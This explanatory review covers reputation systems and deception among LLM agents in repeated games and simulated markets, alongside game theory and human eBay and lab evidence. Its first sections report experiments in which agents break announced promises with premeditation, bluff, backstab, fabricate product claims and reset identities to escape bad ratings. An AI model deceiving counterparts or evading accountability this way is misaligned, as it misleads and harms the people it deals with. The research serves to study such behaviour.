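# Reputation tracking and deception among LLM agents in repeated interactions

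## What do lying, defection and reputation mean for LLM agents?

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, chooses actions on someone's behalf, such as writing messages, accepting offers, setting prices or making moves in a game. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. When agents of different principals deal with each other, either side may gain by misleading the other. Reputation is one of the usual checks on this among people, and researchers have begun to test whether it also works between LLM agents.

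A simulated used-car market gives a concrete case. Karten, Crow and Jin (2026), in *Agent Bazaar*, had Gemini 3 Flash write the listings for twelve sellers and put Gemini, Claude or GPT models in charge of twelve buyers. Only the seller knows whether a car is poor, fair, good or mint. A poor car is worth $5,000 to a buyer, while cars in good condition typically sell for $27,500 to $40,000. Suppose a selling agent describes a poor car as good and asks $30,000. The buying agent reads the description and bids, and its principal is $25,000 worse off. (The experimenters built this cheating into the market: one principal runs several of the sellers and always advertises poor cars as better ones. The set-up therefore shows how misdescription plays out, and leaves open how often a model would choose it.)

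A cheated buyer can refuse to deal with the same seller again if it has a record of the first sale. If the buyer can post a rating, other buyers may also avoid the seller, even though it never cheated them. But if the seller can return under a new name, neither the record nor the rating is attached to that name. *Agent Bazaar* includes both ratings and new names. Buyers vote on whether the seller's description was accurate, and a seller's score is the share of upvotes among its last ten votes. When a score drops below 0.3, the cheating principal retires that identity and opens a new one, which starts at 0.8. Karten and colleagues ran the market both with scores visible and with scores hidden.

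### What an agent remembers

Meeting again matters only if the buying agent has a record of the first sale, and by default it has none. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes language models as stateless, meaning that every call starts from scratch. Apart from what it learned in training, a model can draw only on its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. A chat feels continuous because the software around the model resends the transcript each time, as Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* instructs developers to do. (Anthropic is testing a feature that stores the conversation for them, but a thread expires five minutes after its last request.) The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) points out that bigger context windows enlarge working memory but carry nothing over from one session to the next.

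Information lasts longer only if it is written down and put back into the model's context. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model asks to create, read or edit files in a directory, the developer's application carries out the request, and the model reads the files in later sessions. Experiments tend to use cruder methods. In the repeated games in *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each agent ends a round by scoring the others from 1 to 5 for trust, with a brief comment, and the experimenters paste these notes into its next prompt. A sample note gives another agent 2 out of 5 because it "Announced CHEAP but defected to EXPENSIVE".

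The operator controls what an agent remembers. The memory files sit in the operator's storage, where the operator can edit or delete them. Anthropic's interface also accepts earlier replies that are labelled as the model's but that the model never wrote. An agent's memory can therefore include a betrayal that never took place. Because this memory is text in a prompt, an experiment that finds an effect of memory has tested one particular wording, and another might have a larger or smaller effect.

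### Two games in which cheating pays

Most of the experiments build on the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose, at the same moment, to cooperate or to defect. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, a benchmark of cooperation among LLM agents, use these payoffs, with A's listed first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

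Whatever B does, A earns one more point by defecting: 3 instead of 2 if B cooperates, or 1 instead of 0 if B defects. B faces the same choice. If both defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. More generally, defection means taking the action that benefits oneself at the expense of the others in the interaction.

In the donation game, a donor either pays a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b or keeps its money. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) pairs agents at random and has them switch between the donor and recipient roles from round to round. No pair meets twice, so a recipient cannot repay its donor, and anything the donor gets back has to come from a third agent.

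The two games are closely related. If two agents each decide whether to donate to the other, with c = 1 and b = 2, and each gets one point for taking part, their payoffs match those in the table. If both donate, each gets 2 − 1 + 1 = 2. If only one donates, the donor gets 0 and its partner gets 3. If neither donates, each gets 1.

### Lying and defecting are different acts

Neither game requires agents to communicate, so a donor that keeps its money defects without lying. A lie here is a statement that contradicts what the agent privately knows or plans, so experimenters have to add communication to the games to study lying.

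One of the games in *When Agents Lie* is the diner's dilemma, in which five agents split a restaurant bill equally. A cheap dish gives 5 points of enjoyment and costs 2, and an expensive one gives 10 and costs 8. If all five order the cheap dish, each nets 3. If one switches to the expensive dish, the bill rises to 16 and each share to 3.2, so the switcher nets 6.8 and the other four net 1.8 each. If all five switch, each nets 2. Before ordering, each agent announces which dish it will order.

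An agent that announces cheap and orders expensive has broken a promise and defected as well. But the two can come apart. When the researchers mixed Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 agents at one table, the agents were soon announcing expensive and ordering expensive, which is defection with complete honesty. Groups of Llama-4-Maverick agents did the reverse. They announced expensive, ordered cheap nearly every time, and netted 2.99 of a possible 3. Measured by broken announcements, these groups had one of the worst records in the study, and yet they cooperated almost perfectly. (Every condition in this experiment included the trust notes, so it has no comparison group without memory.)

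Some lies are closer to bluffs than to betrayals. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) ran a game of resources and war among twenty GPT-5 mini agents, with and without a summary of each neighbour's past truthfulness. The agents declare whom they will attack next turn. An agent that threatens an attack and then doesn't attack has bluffed, and may have hurt nobody. One that names one neighbour and attacks another has used a diversion, and one that promises peace and then attacks has committed what the paper calls a backstab. All of these count as lies, but backstabs made up at most 2% of declarations, so a single lying rate for this game would mostly measure deception milder than betrayal.

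The car seller tells a different kind of lie, about an existing fact that only the seller knows and the buyer can't check before paying. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with this problem, using GPT-4o for both buyers and sellers. The seller chooses a true quality and an advertised quality. An honest sale earns the seller $4 at high quality and $1 at low quality, while selling low quality as high earns $6 and costs the buyer $4. A seller who does this lies and defects in a single move. The paper compares a market that has only ratings with one that adds escrow, money the seller deposits in advance and forfeits if a claim proves false. It doesn't include a market without ratings.

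### What a mismatch between word and deed can show

Defection is easy to measure because the experimenter sets the payoffs and can count the moves. False statements of fact are nearly as easy to measure in a simulation, where the experimenter also knows the truth. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) extends the method to free text. It measures fabrication as the share of a merchant agent's added product claims that the product's true attributes do not support. But the merchant sees only some of those attributes. If it invents a false claim about one it never saw, the claim still misleads the buyer, but it does not meet the strict definition of a lie because it contradicts nothing the merchant knew.

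Promises are harder to assess. The usual measure is whether an agent announces one action and takes another. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, apply it to nine models in one-shot games, with no reputation in any condition. The experimenters wrote the announcements. The prompt tells the model that it has publicly announced some action, reports what the others announced, and asks what it will really do. This design is reasonable because every model then faces exactly the same temptations. But a model that departs from an announcement it never made has not shown that it would make a false one. Shi, Zhang and colleagues expect that models which break assigned promises would probably break their own too. The opposite guess seems about as reasonable, since a model that writes its own announcement can pick one it means to keep.

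In the same study, another model, GPT-5.1, read the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises and scored how aware each agent seemed of breaking its word. For most of the nine models, most of the reasoning showed little or no awareness. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents pursue payoffs without reflection. But the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so an agent's failure to mention its promise is weak evidence of whether it knew it was breaking it. Some of the broken promises are also plainly not betrayals. In a fishing game where the lake collapses if the group takes too much, the study counts an agent as having lied if it announced a large catch and then took less to save the lake. Other broken promises hurt both the agent and the group, and look more like miscalculations.

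*When Agents Lie* gives more direct evidence of intent by having each agent write a private plan before it announces anything. If an agent plans to order the expensive option but announces the cheap one, it is contradicting its plan when it speaks. In the games with the most broken promises, more than 90% of the breaches were already in the plan. For GPT-5.2 in the volunteer's dilemma, where one agent must bear a cost or everyone loses, the figure was 4.5%. Agents in that game hear all the announcements before they act, so one that offered to volunteer may drop out when it learns that another has offered too. The plans also reveal agents that meant to deceive but then kept their word, which a comparison of announcement and action would count as honest. However, the plan is still text from the same model, and Shi and colleagues describe the premeditation as self-reported.

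### Memory, public records and lasting names

Future partners can't see an agent's intent, so they have to rely on what somebody observed and recorded. A reputation system is any arrangement that collects information about past conduct and shows it to future partners. People also use "reputation tracking" for looser things, and it helps to distinguish these from reputation systems.

Reputation can mean an agent's private memory of a partner, such as its notes on how much to trust that partner. Private memory allows direct reciprocity, which means treating a partner based on how that partner treated you. The classic example is tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the partner's last move. Tewolde and colleagues test direct reciprocity by having the same agents play each other repeatedly and showing them all past moves.

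A public record also lets strangers use the information. This supports indirect reciprocity, in which agents treat a partner according to how that partner treated others. Tewolde and colleagues test indirect reciprocity by giving each agent new partners every round and showing it their histories. Ratings and gossip are both kinds of public record. Gossip consists of messages in which agents report and judge what others did. In the donation game of Zhu and colleagues, only the donor and the recipient see the donor's choice, and the recipient then broadcasts a message about it to everyone. Whether direct or indirect reciprocity can sustain cooperation depends on how likely further rounds are and on who observes what.

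The contents of the record also matter. Gossip can be false, and even an accurate log of moves can mislead if it records a refusal to help without showing whether the agent turned away a cheat or an honest partner. A record of lies also differs from a record of defections. Bhandary and colleagues show their agents how truthful each neighbour has been, so an agent that announces every attack and carries it out has a perfect record of honesty.

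Memory and public records both link conduct to a name, so reputation also requires a persistent identity, an identifier that stays attached to the same agent or principal. A human trader's name usually belongs to one person with one memory. The operator of an LLM agent can replace the model or wipe its memory files and keep the name, or change only the name and leave the agent as it is. In the used-car market of Karten and colleagues, a cheat that has just reopened under a new identity has a score of 0.8, higher than the 0.7 of an honest seller with three stray downvotes among its last ten votes.

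## When does game theory predict that reputation keeps players honest?

Defecting is always the better move in a single prisoner's dilemma, but if the two players meet again, the partner can respond, and the defector may lose more later than it gained. The folk theorem describes when this can sustain cooperation. It applies when the game has no known end, players care enough about later rounds, and everyone sees every move. Any outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others can force on it can then be an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies that no player gains by abandoning alone. Mutual cooperation qualifies in the dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, because it gives each player 2 a round, and the others can't force a player below 1, since it can always defect. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and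 Maskin, 1986) proves a stronger version in which threats of punishment must also be credible, meaning that players would want to carry them out.

### How long a future cooperation needs

The simplest strategy that does the job is grim trigger: cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever. Let δ be the continuation probability, the chance that another round follows. The expected number of rounds, counting the present one, is 1/(1 − δ). A player that keeps cooperating with a grim-trigger partner expects 2/(1 − δ) points in total. A player that defects now gets 3 at once and 1 in every later round, which comes to 3 + δ/(1 − δ). So cooperation holds if

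2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, or δ ≥ 0.5. Defecting gains one point now and loses one point in each later round, so it has no net benefit once a player expects at least one more round on average.

The threshold is not specific to grim trigger. Fudenberg and Maskin point out that in a prisoner's dilemma with the same cutoff, defecting in every round is the only equilibrium below one half, but many others exist at exactly one half.

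Zhu and colleagues make a similar calculation for their donation game, assuming a public record of every move. Because the roles alternate, a donor that gives pays the cost c now, receives the benefit b next round, pays c again in the round after, and so on. Here δ can also be a discount factor, the weight a player puts on payoffs one round later, because a point that arrives with probability 0.8 and a point that counts for 0.8 enter the sum in the same way. The total is

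−c + δb − δ²c + δ³b − … = (δb − c)/(1 − δ²).

A donor that refuses loses nothing, but nobody gives to it again, so its total payoff is zero. Giving is therefore worthwhile if the discount factor δ ≥ c/b. With c = 1 and b = 2, the threshold is again 0.5, and if b is ten times c, it falls to 0.1. Without the public record, no discount factor is high enough, because the donor never meets this recipient again and nobody else finds out that it refused.

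### Missed defections and false accusations

Real records miss things. Suppose a player meets a new partner each round who knows only what the record contains, and the record catches a defection with probability p. Take a continuation probability of 0.8, the value in the main experiments of Tewolde and colleagues. A player expects five rounds, so steady cooperation is worth 10 and a future of mutual defection is worth 5. A player that defects once gets 3 now. If another round follows, its future is worth 5 with probability p and 10 otherwise, or 10 − 5p on average. Cooperation needs

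3 + 0.8(10 − 5p) ≤ 10,

which gives p ≥ 0.25. (Checking one defection is enough, since if a single one doesn't pay, a series of them doesn't either.) For other continuation probabilities the requirement is p ≥ (1 − δ)/δ. At 0.9 the record needs to catch only one defection in nine, but at 0.5 it has to catch every one. A long future can make up for poor monitoring, up to a point.

False accusations do damage differently, by punishing cooperators. Suppose the record also permanently marks a cooperating player as a defector with probability q each round, and assume for simplicity that the player's partners have clean records. At a continuation probability of 0.8, the detection requirement becomes p ≥ 0.25 + 2q. The requirement rises partly because cooperation no longer guarantees a clean record, and partly because a clean record is worth less if an error may later destroy it anyway. With q =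 0.1, the required detection rate rises from 25% to 45% of defections. Even at that rate, a player that never defects earns about 8.6 points on average instead of 10.

The classic treatment of this problem is Green and Porter's (1984) *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, which models a cartel. Firms agree to restrict output but can observe only the market price, which falls if a firm cheats or if demand is weak. When the price drops below a set trigger, every firm returns to competitive output for a fixed period before resuming the restriction. In equilibrium no firm ever cheats, yet price wars still recur because demand is sometimes low. It seems odd that the firms punish even though they can work out that nobody cheated, but if low prices had no consequences, each firm would start to overproduce. When the evidence is noisy, deterrence therefore requires some punishment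 of innocent players. Limiting the length of the punishment, as Green and Porter do, reduces the harm.

Everyone suffers in these price wars because firms can't tell from the price who overproduced. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) shows that the folk theorem can still hold despite noise if public outcomes help identify who deviated. Roughly, for any two players, a deviation by one must produce a different pattern of outcomes from a deviation by the other. Suppose two agents deliver a joint project, and the record contains only whether it failed. If shirking by either agent raises the chance of failure from 10% to 40%, no number of failures will show which of them shirked, but a record of each agent's own deliveries would.

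*Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) surveys results on how much information a large population needs to sustain cooperation. When individual conduct is noisy, a single aggregate signal, such as the average quality in a market, gives each player almost no reason to behave honestly, because one player's conduct hardly changes it. The amount of information has to grow with the number of players, unless they are extraordinarily patient. A rating system that scores each seller separately provides this growth, since each new seller adds a score.

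### Cooperation among strangers

A large community can punish a cheat without keeping any records, even if the same two players may never meet again. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) gives an example in which everyone cooperates even though each player knows only its own experience. A player that suffers a defection starts defecting against everyone it meets, those partners do the same, and defection spreads until it reaches the original cheat. Players cooperate to avoid starting this contagion.

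*Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) shows that contagion can survive small amounts of noise and stay nearly efficient if players occasionally restart cooperation, for example on a random signal that all of them see. Without restarts, one mistake could end cooperation across the whole community.

Contagion also takes time, because the number of defectors can at most double each round. Among 1,000 players, it needs at least ten rounds to reach everyone. At a continuation probability of 0.8, a player expects only five rounds in total, so a cheater would usually be gone before the punishment arrived. In markets, the punishment may never start to spread. Wolitzky gives the example of sellers who choose quality and buyers who choose whether to buy. A buyer cheated by one seller has little reason to avoid the next, who probably had nothing to do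 with it.

The worst problem is players who always defect. Suppose each player has a small independent chance of being this type. Wolitzky reports that in a large enough population where players cannot recognise each other, average payoffs then fall close to those of universal defection in every equilibrium, however patient the other players are. Letting players recognise each other does not help much if any given pair meets too rarely. Cooperation becomes possible again if partners can share opinions about everyone else before they play, because the information available to each player then grows with the population.

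### Records, and why they may need context

A central record is a more direct way to keep players honest. Kandori proves a folk theorem for communities whose members carry labels, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, if the community updates the labels systematically. Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite developed a similar idea in 1995 for populations so large that contagion would never reach a player who cheated.

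Wolitzky describes a version that is easy to follow for the prisoner's dilemma. A player's record is Good if all its past meetings ended in mutual cooperation or mutual defection, and Bad otherwise. Two players with Good records cooperate, and in any other pairing both defect. A player that cheats a Good partner turns Bad permanently, while a player that defects against a Bad partner, who also defects, stays Good. (The rule is crude. A player that cooperates and gets cheated turns Bad as well. This doesn't upset the equilibrium, because no player can gain by departing from it alone, but nobody would design a marketplace that way.)

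This record has to include the partner's move as well as the player's own. Image scoring, which Nowak and Sigmund introduced in 1998, is a simpler alternative in which cooperation raises a player's score and defection lowers it, whoever the partner was. A player who punishes a cheat by defecting therefore loses score too.

In some prisoner's dilemmas, defecting gains a player one point whether the partner cooperates or defects. If the record contains only a player's own moves, adding a cooperative move has the same future value against any partner. That value must be at least one point for the player to cooperate with cooperators, and at most one point for the player to be willing to defect against defectors. It must therefore be exactly one point, which leaves the player indifferent between cooperating and defecting, whoever the partner is. Indifference is a weak basis for a norm. In dilemmas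 where defecting gains more against a cooperator than against a defector, no value meets both conditions. Wolitzky reports that always defecting is then the only strict equilibrium (one in which every player would do worse by switching), however patient the players are.

Zhu and colleagues' proof that truthful gossip can sustain donations doesn't cover the case where a donor meets a known defector. In the proof, donors refuse any recipient that someone has reported for defecting, and recipients report every refusal as a defection. A donor that follows this rule and refuses a known defector is therefore reported too, and nobody will give to it again, so it would do better to help the defector. The result can be repaired if the recipient's message distinguishes deserved refusals from undeserved ones, which messages in ordinary language can do.

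Biologists arrived at the same requirement by asking which norms survive evolutionary competition. Ohtsuki and Iwasa identified eight successful rules, now known as the leading eight, for pairs in which one player can help the other. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes what the rules have in common: a recipient in good standing deserves help, and a donor in good standing should refuse to help a recipient in bad standing. An observer applying these rules needs to know whom a player defected against and what that partner's standing was.

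Wei and colleagues extend the analysis to groups playing a public goods game, where each player decides whether to contribute to a common pool. Under the most robust norms, a good player contributes when all the others are good and holds back when exactly one is bad. Their model also distinguishes between wrongly recording a player as bad and wrongly recording a player as good. Reducing the first error allows many more norms to sustain a high level of cooperation, while reducing the second adds only norms under which cooperation stays low. At least in this model, a designer therefore gains more by reducing the first error.

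Researchers still disagree about how much context a record needs. Tewolde and colleagues can guarantee cooperation backed by credible threats when players see both their partner's interactions and the histories of that partner's past partners. When players see only the partner's own interactions, the guarantee is weaker. They also note that people seem to judge by simpler rules. In *Observations on Cooperation*, Heller and Mohlin (2017) study players who see only a few of a partner's past actions. They find that a small fraction of players with fixed behaviour destabilises the mechanisms earlier theorists proposed, but that another combination of strategies sustains cooperation in various environments.

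The problem doesn't arise when a player can decline to deal with a bad partner and does worse by declining than by being treated well. A record of the partner's own conduct is then enough. Nobody is tempted to walk away from a partner who is about to cooperate, so the record doesn't need to distinguish punishment from exploitation. Buyers in a marketplace can usually decline, which suggests that simple seller ratings could work there even though image scoring struggles in the prisoner's dilemma.

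More detailed records can even make reputation less effective. Wolitzky discusses a lending model by Bhaskar and Thomas in which lenders see exactly what a borrower did over a limited number of past periods. A borrower whose only default is about to drop out of the record will soon look clean, so lenders have no reason to refuse a loan now. Lenders therefore ignore defaults in the oldest period, and the same reasoning then applies to the next oldest, until the record no longer deters default at all. Lending can survive if lenders learn only whether the borrower defaulted at any point in those periods.

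### What a known last round does

All of this assumes that nobody knows when the game will end. If both players know there will be exactly ten rounds, both defect in round ten because no later round can be affected. Since both will defect in round ten whatever happens in round nine, they defect in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so both defect from the start. Zhu and colleagues prove that this also happens in the donation game with a complete public record, so even a very good reputation system can't help if the last round is known.

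People often cooperate in such games anyway. The best-known explanation, by Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson (1982), relies on players being slightly unsure what kind of partner they face. Suppose the partner always follows grim trigger with probability x, and is otherwise selfish and defects from the start. With n rounds left, a player that always defects gets n + 2 points from a grim-trigger partner. One that defects only in the last round gets 2n + 1, which is n − 1 more. Against a selfish partner, a player that tries cooperating once loses one point. So trust is worthwhile if x(n − 1) ≥ 1 − x, or x ≥ 1/n, which means a 10% chance is enough with ten rounds left.

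A selfish partner that understands this has a reason to cooperate from the start, because imitating grim trigger lets it collect the benefits of cooperation for several rounds. A reputation for being "irrational" is then worth keeping. The uncertainty restores cooperation only until near the end, when too little is left to gain.

The prediction depends heavily on what the players are unsure about. A small chance of meeting a committed reciprocator can sustain cooperation in a short two-player game, but a small chance of meeting a committed defector stops contagion from sustaining it in a large population. Fudenberg and Maskin show that a theorist who chooses the right kind of irrationality can get any outcome the folk theorem allows for an infinitely repeated game, however small the probability of that irrationality. This makes the explanation hard to refute without independent evidence about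 which types exist.

Some players might also cooperate before a known end because they care about each other's payoffs, rather than to protect a reputation. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996), in *Cooperation without Reputation*, examined both explanations by comparing how human players behaved in one-shot and finitely repeated games. An agent that cooperates in a one-shot game can't be doing so to protect its reputation in that game.

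### Lying and the spending of trust

Lying needs its own theory because a statement, unlike defection, changes payoffs only if somebody believes it. The usual starting point is cheap talk, meaning messages that don't directly affect payoffs and don't bind anyone. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel studied an informed sender who advises a receiver whose choice affects them both. How much the receiver can learn depends on how closely their interests agree.

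Suppose the receiver's best choice is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and only the sender knows it. The sender would like the receiver to choose 0.1 too high. An exact report isn't credible, because the sender would inflate it. But the sender can credibly report whether the number is above or below 0.3. At exactly 0.3, the sender wants the receiver to choose 0.4, and the receiver's two possible responses, 0.15 and 0.65, are equally far from that. Below 0.3 the sender prefers the lower response and above it the higher one, so it has no reason to lie. If the sender wanted the receiver to choose 0.25 or more too high, no message would carry any information.

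By this standard, a promise to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma carries no information. Whatever a player plans to do, it wants its partner to cooperate, so players with good and bad intentions would make the same promise. Similarly, a rational buyer ignores a used-car seller's description if the seller wants the highest price regardless of the car's quality. Deception in a one-shot game therefore succeeds only if the receiver trusts the sender more than it should in theory, or has some reason to think that this sender is different.

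Repeated interaction gives players a reason to be honest. In Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), the receiver doesn't know whether the sender is a friend, who shares its interests, or an enemy, whose interests are opposed. Accurate advice makes the sender more credible, so an enemy may tell the truth for a while, even though this hurts it in the short run, and then lie when the stakes are high enough. The enemy loses its credibility when the receiver finds out, but by then it has gained something worthwhile from the lie.

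The earlier numbers give an idea of when a purely selfish agent would do this. If honest business brings 2 points a round and the continuation probability is 0.8, the future is worth 8 points. If a discovered lie ends all further business, the agent stays honest as long as lying gains it less than 8 points more than telling the truth. It could tell the truth in fifty small deals, then lie in the first deal where lying gains it 20 points more. The fifty honest deals are therefore good evidence about the next small deal but rather poor evidence about a large one.

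Detection also works differently for lies. A record can reveal a broken promise if it contains both the promise and the action, but it can reveal a false statement of fact only if someone later learns the truth. Where that rarely happens, p is small and the record deters few lies, even if it contains every defection that buyers can see. The reports that make up a reputation can also be lies. In the gossip model of Zhu and colleagues, a recipient's later payoffs don't depend on what it reports, so it neither gains nor loses by telling the truth, and a small bribe or a grudge would be enough to make it lie.

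### Honesty is possible, but so is universal defection

Under all of these mechanisms, it is still an equilibrium for everyone to defect regardless of the record. If everyone else does so, an agent that cooperates loses a point today and gains nothing later. Zhu and colleagues and Tewolde and colleagues both note that unconditional defection remains an equilibrium in their reputation games, and Wei and colleagues find that it is evolutionarily stable under every social norm in their model. A good record sustains cooperation only if the players expect each other to act on it. Somebody or something has to bring them to the good equilibrium, which Wolitzky calls the problem of the "missing choreographer", a phrase from Bowles and Gintis.

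So the folk theorem shows that honesty is possible and does not predict it. Strictly speaking, an experiment in which agents defect throughout is consistent with the theory, and so is one in which they always cooperate at a continuation probability of 0.9. To get predictions, one has to add the assumption that players find cooperation more often when it is easier to sustain. This is plausible for people. In the experiment in *Cooperation under the shadow of the future*, human players cooperated 9% of the time in one-shot dilemmas and 38% of the time at a continuation probability of 3/4, which is a clear effect and still far from full cooperation. Whether the assumption holds for LLM agents is an empirical matter. If it does, experiments should find the following:

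- Agents cooperate more when the future is longer, with the main change around the threshold: a continuation probability of 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, or a discount factor of c/b in the donation game.
- Better monitoring increases cooperation. This covers catching more defections, making fewer false accusations and, where agents cannot simply walk away, recording whom an agent defected against.
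- Agents cooperate less when they know which round is the last, and if they cooperate at all, they stop near the end.
- Lies are most common where nobody can check them, where a single deal is worth more than the agent's future business, and close to a known end.

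## How well do reputation systems work among people?

People have rated each other in online marketplaces since the 1990s, but it is hard to show that the ratings themselves matter. eBay sellers with good records may get higher prices because they write better listings, answer questions faster and stock better goods. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, list fifteen earlier studies with inconsistent results. Most found some benefit from positive ratings, but three found none. Another found that better net scores raised prices, but that sellers with a larger share of negative ratings attracted more bids.

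### One dealer under eight names

Resnick and colleagues had one dealer sell under several identities to separate the effect of the rating from that of the seller. John Swanson, a co-author, sold vintage postcards on eBay. His net score, the number of users who had rated him positively minus the number who had rated him negatively, was above 2,000, with one negative. He opened seven new identities and prepared 200 matched pairs of postcard lots. One lot in each pair, chosen at random, was sold under his established name and the other under a new one, two weeks apart. Swanson described, packed and shipped everything himself, so the service was the same throughout.

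In the 198 usable pairs, the established identity sold 63% of its lots and the new ones sold 56%. Allowing for unsold lots, buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more to the established identity, or about $1.20 on a $15 lot. This is the best field evidence that reputation raises prices, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1% to 19%. Some of the premium may also come from buyers' private memory, since Swanson's past customers made up 24% of the bidders on his established identity's lots and only 11% on the others, counting each bidder once per lot.

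A premium of $1.20 per sale can deter cheating when a dealer expects to make many more sales. A dealer who takes $15 for a lot and never ships it gains at most about $15. If this ruined his reputation, he would lose about $1.20 on each later sale, so after 13 sales he would have lost more than he gained. Swanson typically listed dozens of items a week, but the premium would be a weak deterrent for someone with only a few more things to sell.

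This also assumes that a complaint ruins the seller's reputation, and a second experiment suggests it often didn't. The researchers bought lots from three of the new identities and left one or two negative comments on each, saying the goods were not as described or in worse condition than advertised. Swanson then listed 35 more matched pairs. The identities with clean records sold 16 lots and those with negative comments sold 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Buyers had reason to care, since earlier eBay data showed that sellers with short records and one previous complaint had problems in 2.5% of sales, compared with 0.7% for those with none. Resnick and colleagues suspect most buyers looked only at the net score on the listing page and never clicked through to the comments.

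### Strangers, records and regular partners

Laboratory markets can show how people trade without any ratings, which eBay can't. Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004), in *How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms*, had 144 students trade for 30 rounds, switching between buyer and seller. The buyer either kept 35 cents or sent it to the seller. If the seller then shipped, both ended up with 50 cents; otherwise the seller had 70 cents and the buyer had nothing.

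One group of 48 met a new partner each round and saw no histories. Another group also met new partners, but buyers saw the seller's complete shipping record. In the last group, each person kept the same partner throughout.

| Market | Buyers who placed an order | Buyers who ordered from a seller with no record yet |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers without records | 37% | 65% |
| Strangers with records | 56% | 77% |
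| Fixed partners | 83% | 93% |

Showing buyers the sellers' records multiplied the number of completed trades by 2.8, and trading with a fixed partner raised it by a further factor of 1.8. Buyers used the records, ordering 65% of the time if the seller had shipped the last order and 33% of the time if not.

Standard theory doesn't predict the gap between strangers with records and fixed partners. In theory, a seller should have the same reason to ship whether the next buyer is the same person or someone else, as long as that buyer knows what the seller did. Bolton and colleagues trace the gap to side effects of trading with strangers. A buyer who tries an unknown seller takes the risk alone, while later buyers get most of the benefit of the information. In the market with records, ordering from a seller with no record returned 31 cents on average, less than the 35 cents from not buying. With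 fixed partners, the buyer who takes the risk also benefits from the information.

Bad experiences also spread to honest sellers. A seller who had shipped the last order was 11 percentage points more likely than average to get an order from a buyer whose own last purchase had gone well. If someone else had cheated the buyer, the advantage shrank to 2 points. (Competition seems to help. In later experiments where buyers could choose between sellers, most of the advantage of fixed partners disappeared.)

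Trade held fairly steady in both markets with histories, then collapsed in the last two rounds. The theory of Kreps and colleagues predicts much the same pattern when players are slightly unsure about each other. Strict backward reasoning predicts no trade at all, because everyone knew that the game would last 30 rounds.

This market is also close to a best case for ratings. The computer recorded every shipment correctly, and nobody had to write a review, worry about how the person they rated would respond, or wonder whether a rating was fake.

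### After the first complaint, and before leaving

Real sellers don't have a fixed last round, but some know when they intend to leave. *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortaçsu, 2010) followed eBay sellers over time. A typical seller's weekly sales were growing by 5% before the first negative rating and shrinking by 8% after it. Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first and had much less effect on sales.

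This looks like a stronger reaction than Resnick and colleagues found, although the two results are not directly comparable. Cabral and Hortaçsu observed sellers and did not assign their ratings, so a bad month could have caused both the complaint and the fall in sales. eBay also changed its display. According to Resnick and colleagues, an earlier version of Cabral and Hortaçsu's work found that the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began to show it in 2003.

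One possible reason further complaints come faster is that a seller with a damaged reputation has less to protect and so makes less effort, as in the model in Cabral and Hortaçsu's earlier draft. Another is that buyers might complain more readily once somebody else has.

Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave, and just before leaving, sellers received more negative ratings than their lifetime average. This fits the theoretical prediction that sellers will exploit a good reputation when they know they will soon leave. But the bad ratings may instead have driven them out, or a failing business may have caused both the ratings and the departure.

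The draft also describes an easy way for a future seller to build a good reputation on eBay, which at that time added together the ratings a user received as a buyer and as a seller. The user could earn good ratings by buying things and paying for them, but those ratings are weak evidence of whether the user will ship goods as described.

### Revenge, flattery and scores that are nearly all perfect

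Honest criticism becomes risky when both sides of a trade can openly rate each other. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012) analysed about 700,000 eBay transactions from 2006 and 2007 in *Engineering Trust*. When both sides left a bad rating, the buyer had rated first in more than 85% of cases. Sellers who gave a bad rating did so a median of 0.8 days after the buyer's rating if that rating was also bad, and 3 days after if it was good. The timing suggests that sellers were retaliating, and buyers who expect retaliation may choose not to leave a rating.

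Praise was also reciprocal. Sellers rated 87% of the buyers who had already rated them and only 51% of those who hadn't. Some sellers wrote to buyers offering good feedback in return for the same. Trading praise inflates everyone's ratings, but it also leads people to rate ordinary, satisfactory trades that would otherwise go unrated.

Users give higher ratings when they fear a bad rating in return or hope for a good one. Among eBay users with at least one rating, 67% had a perfect record. Yet Dellarocas and Wood, who accounted for buyers who left no rating, estimated that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied in about 21% of transactions. With this rating inflation, scores are so close to the top that buyers can no longer use them to tell good sellers from mediocre ones.

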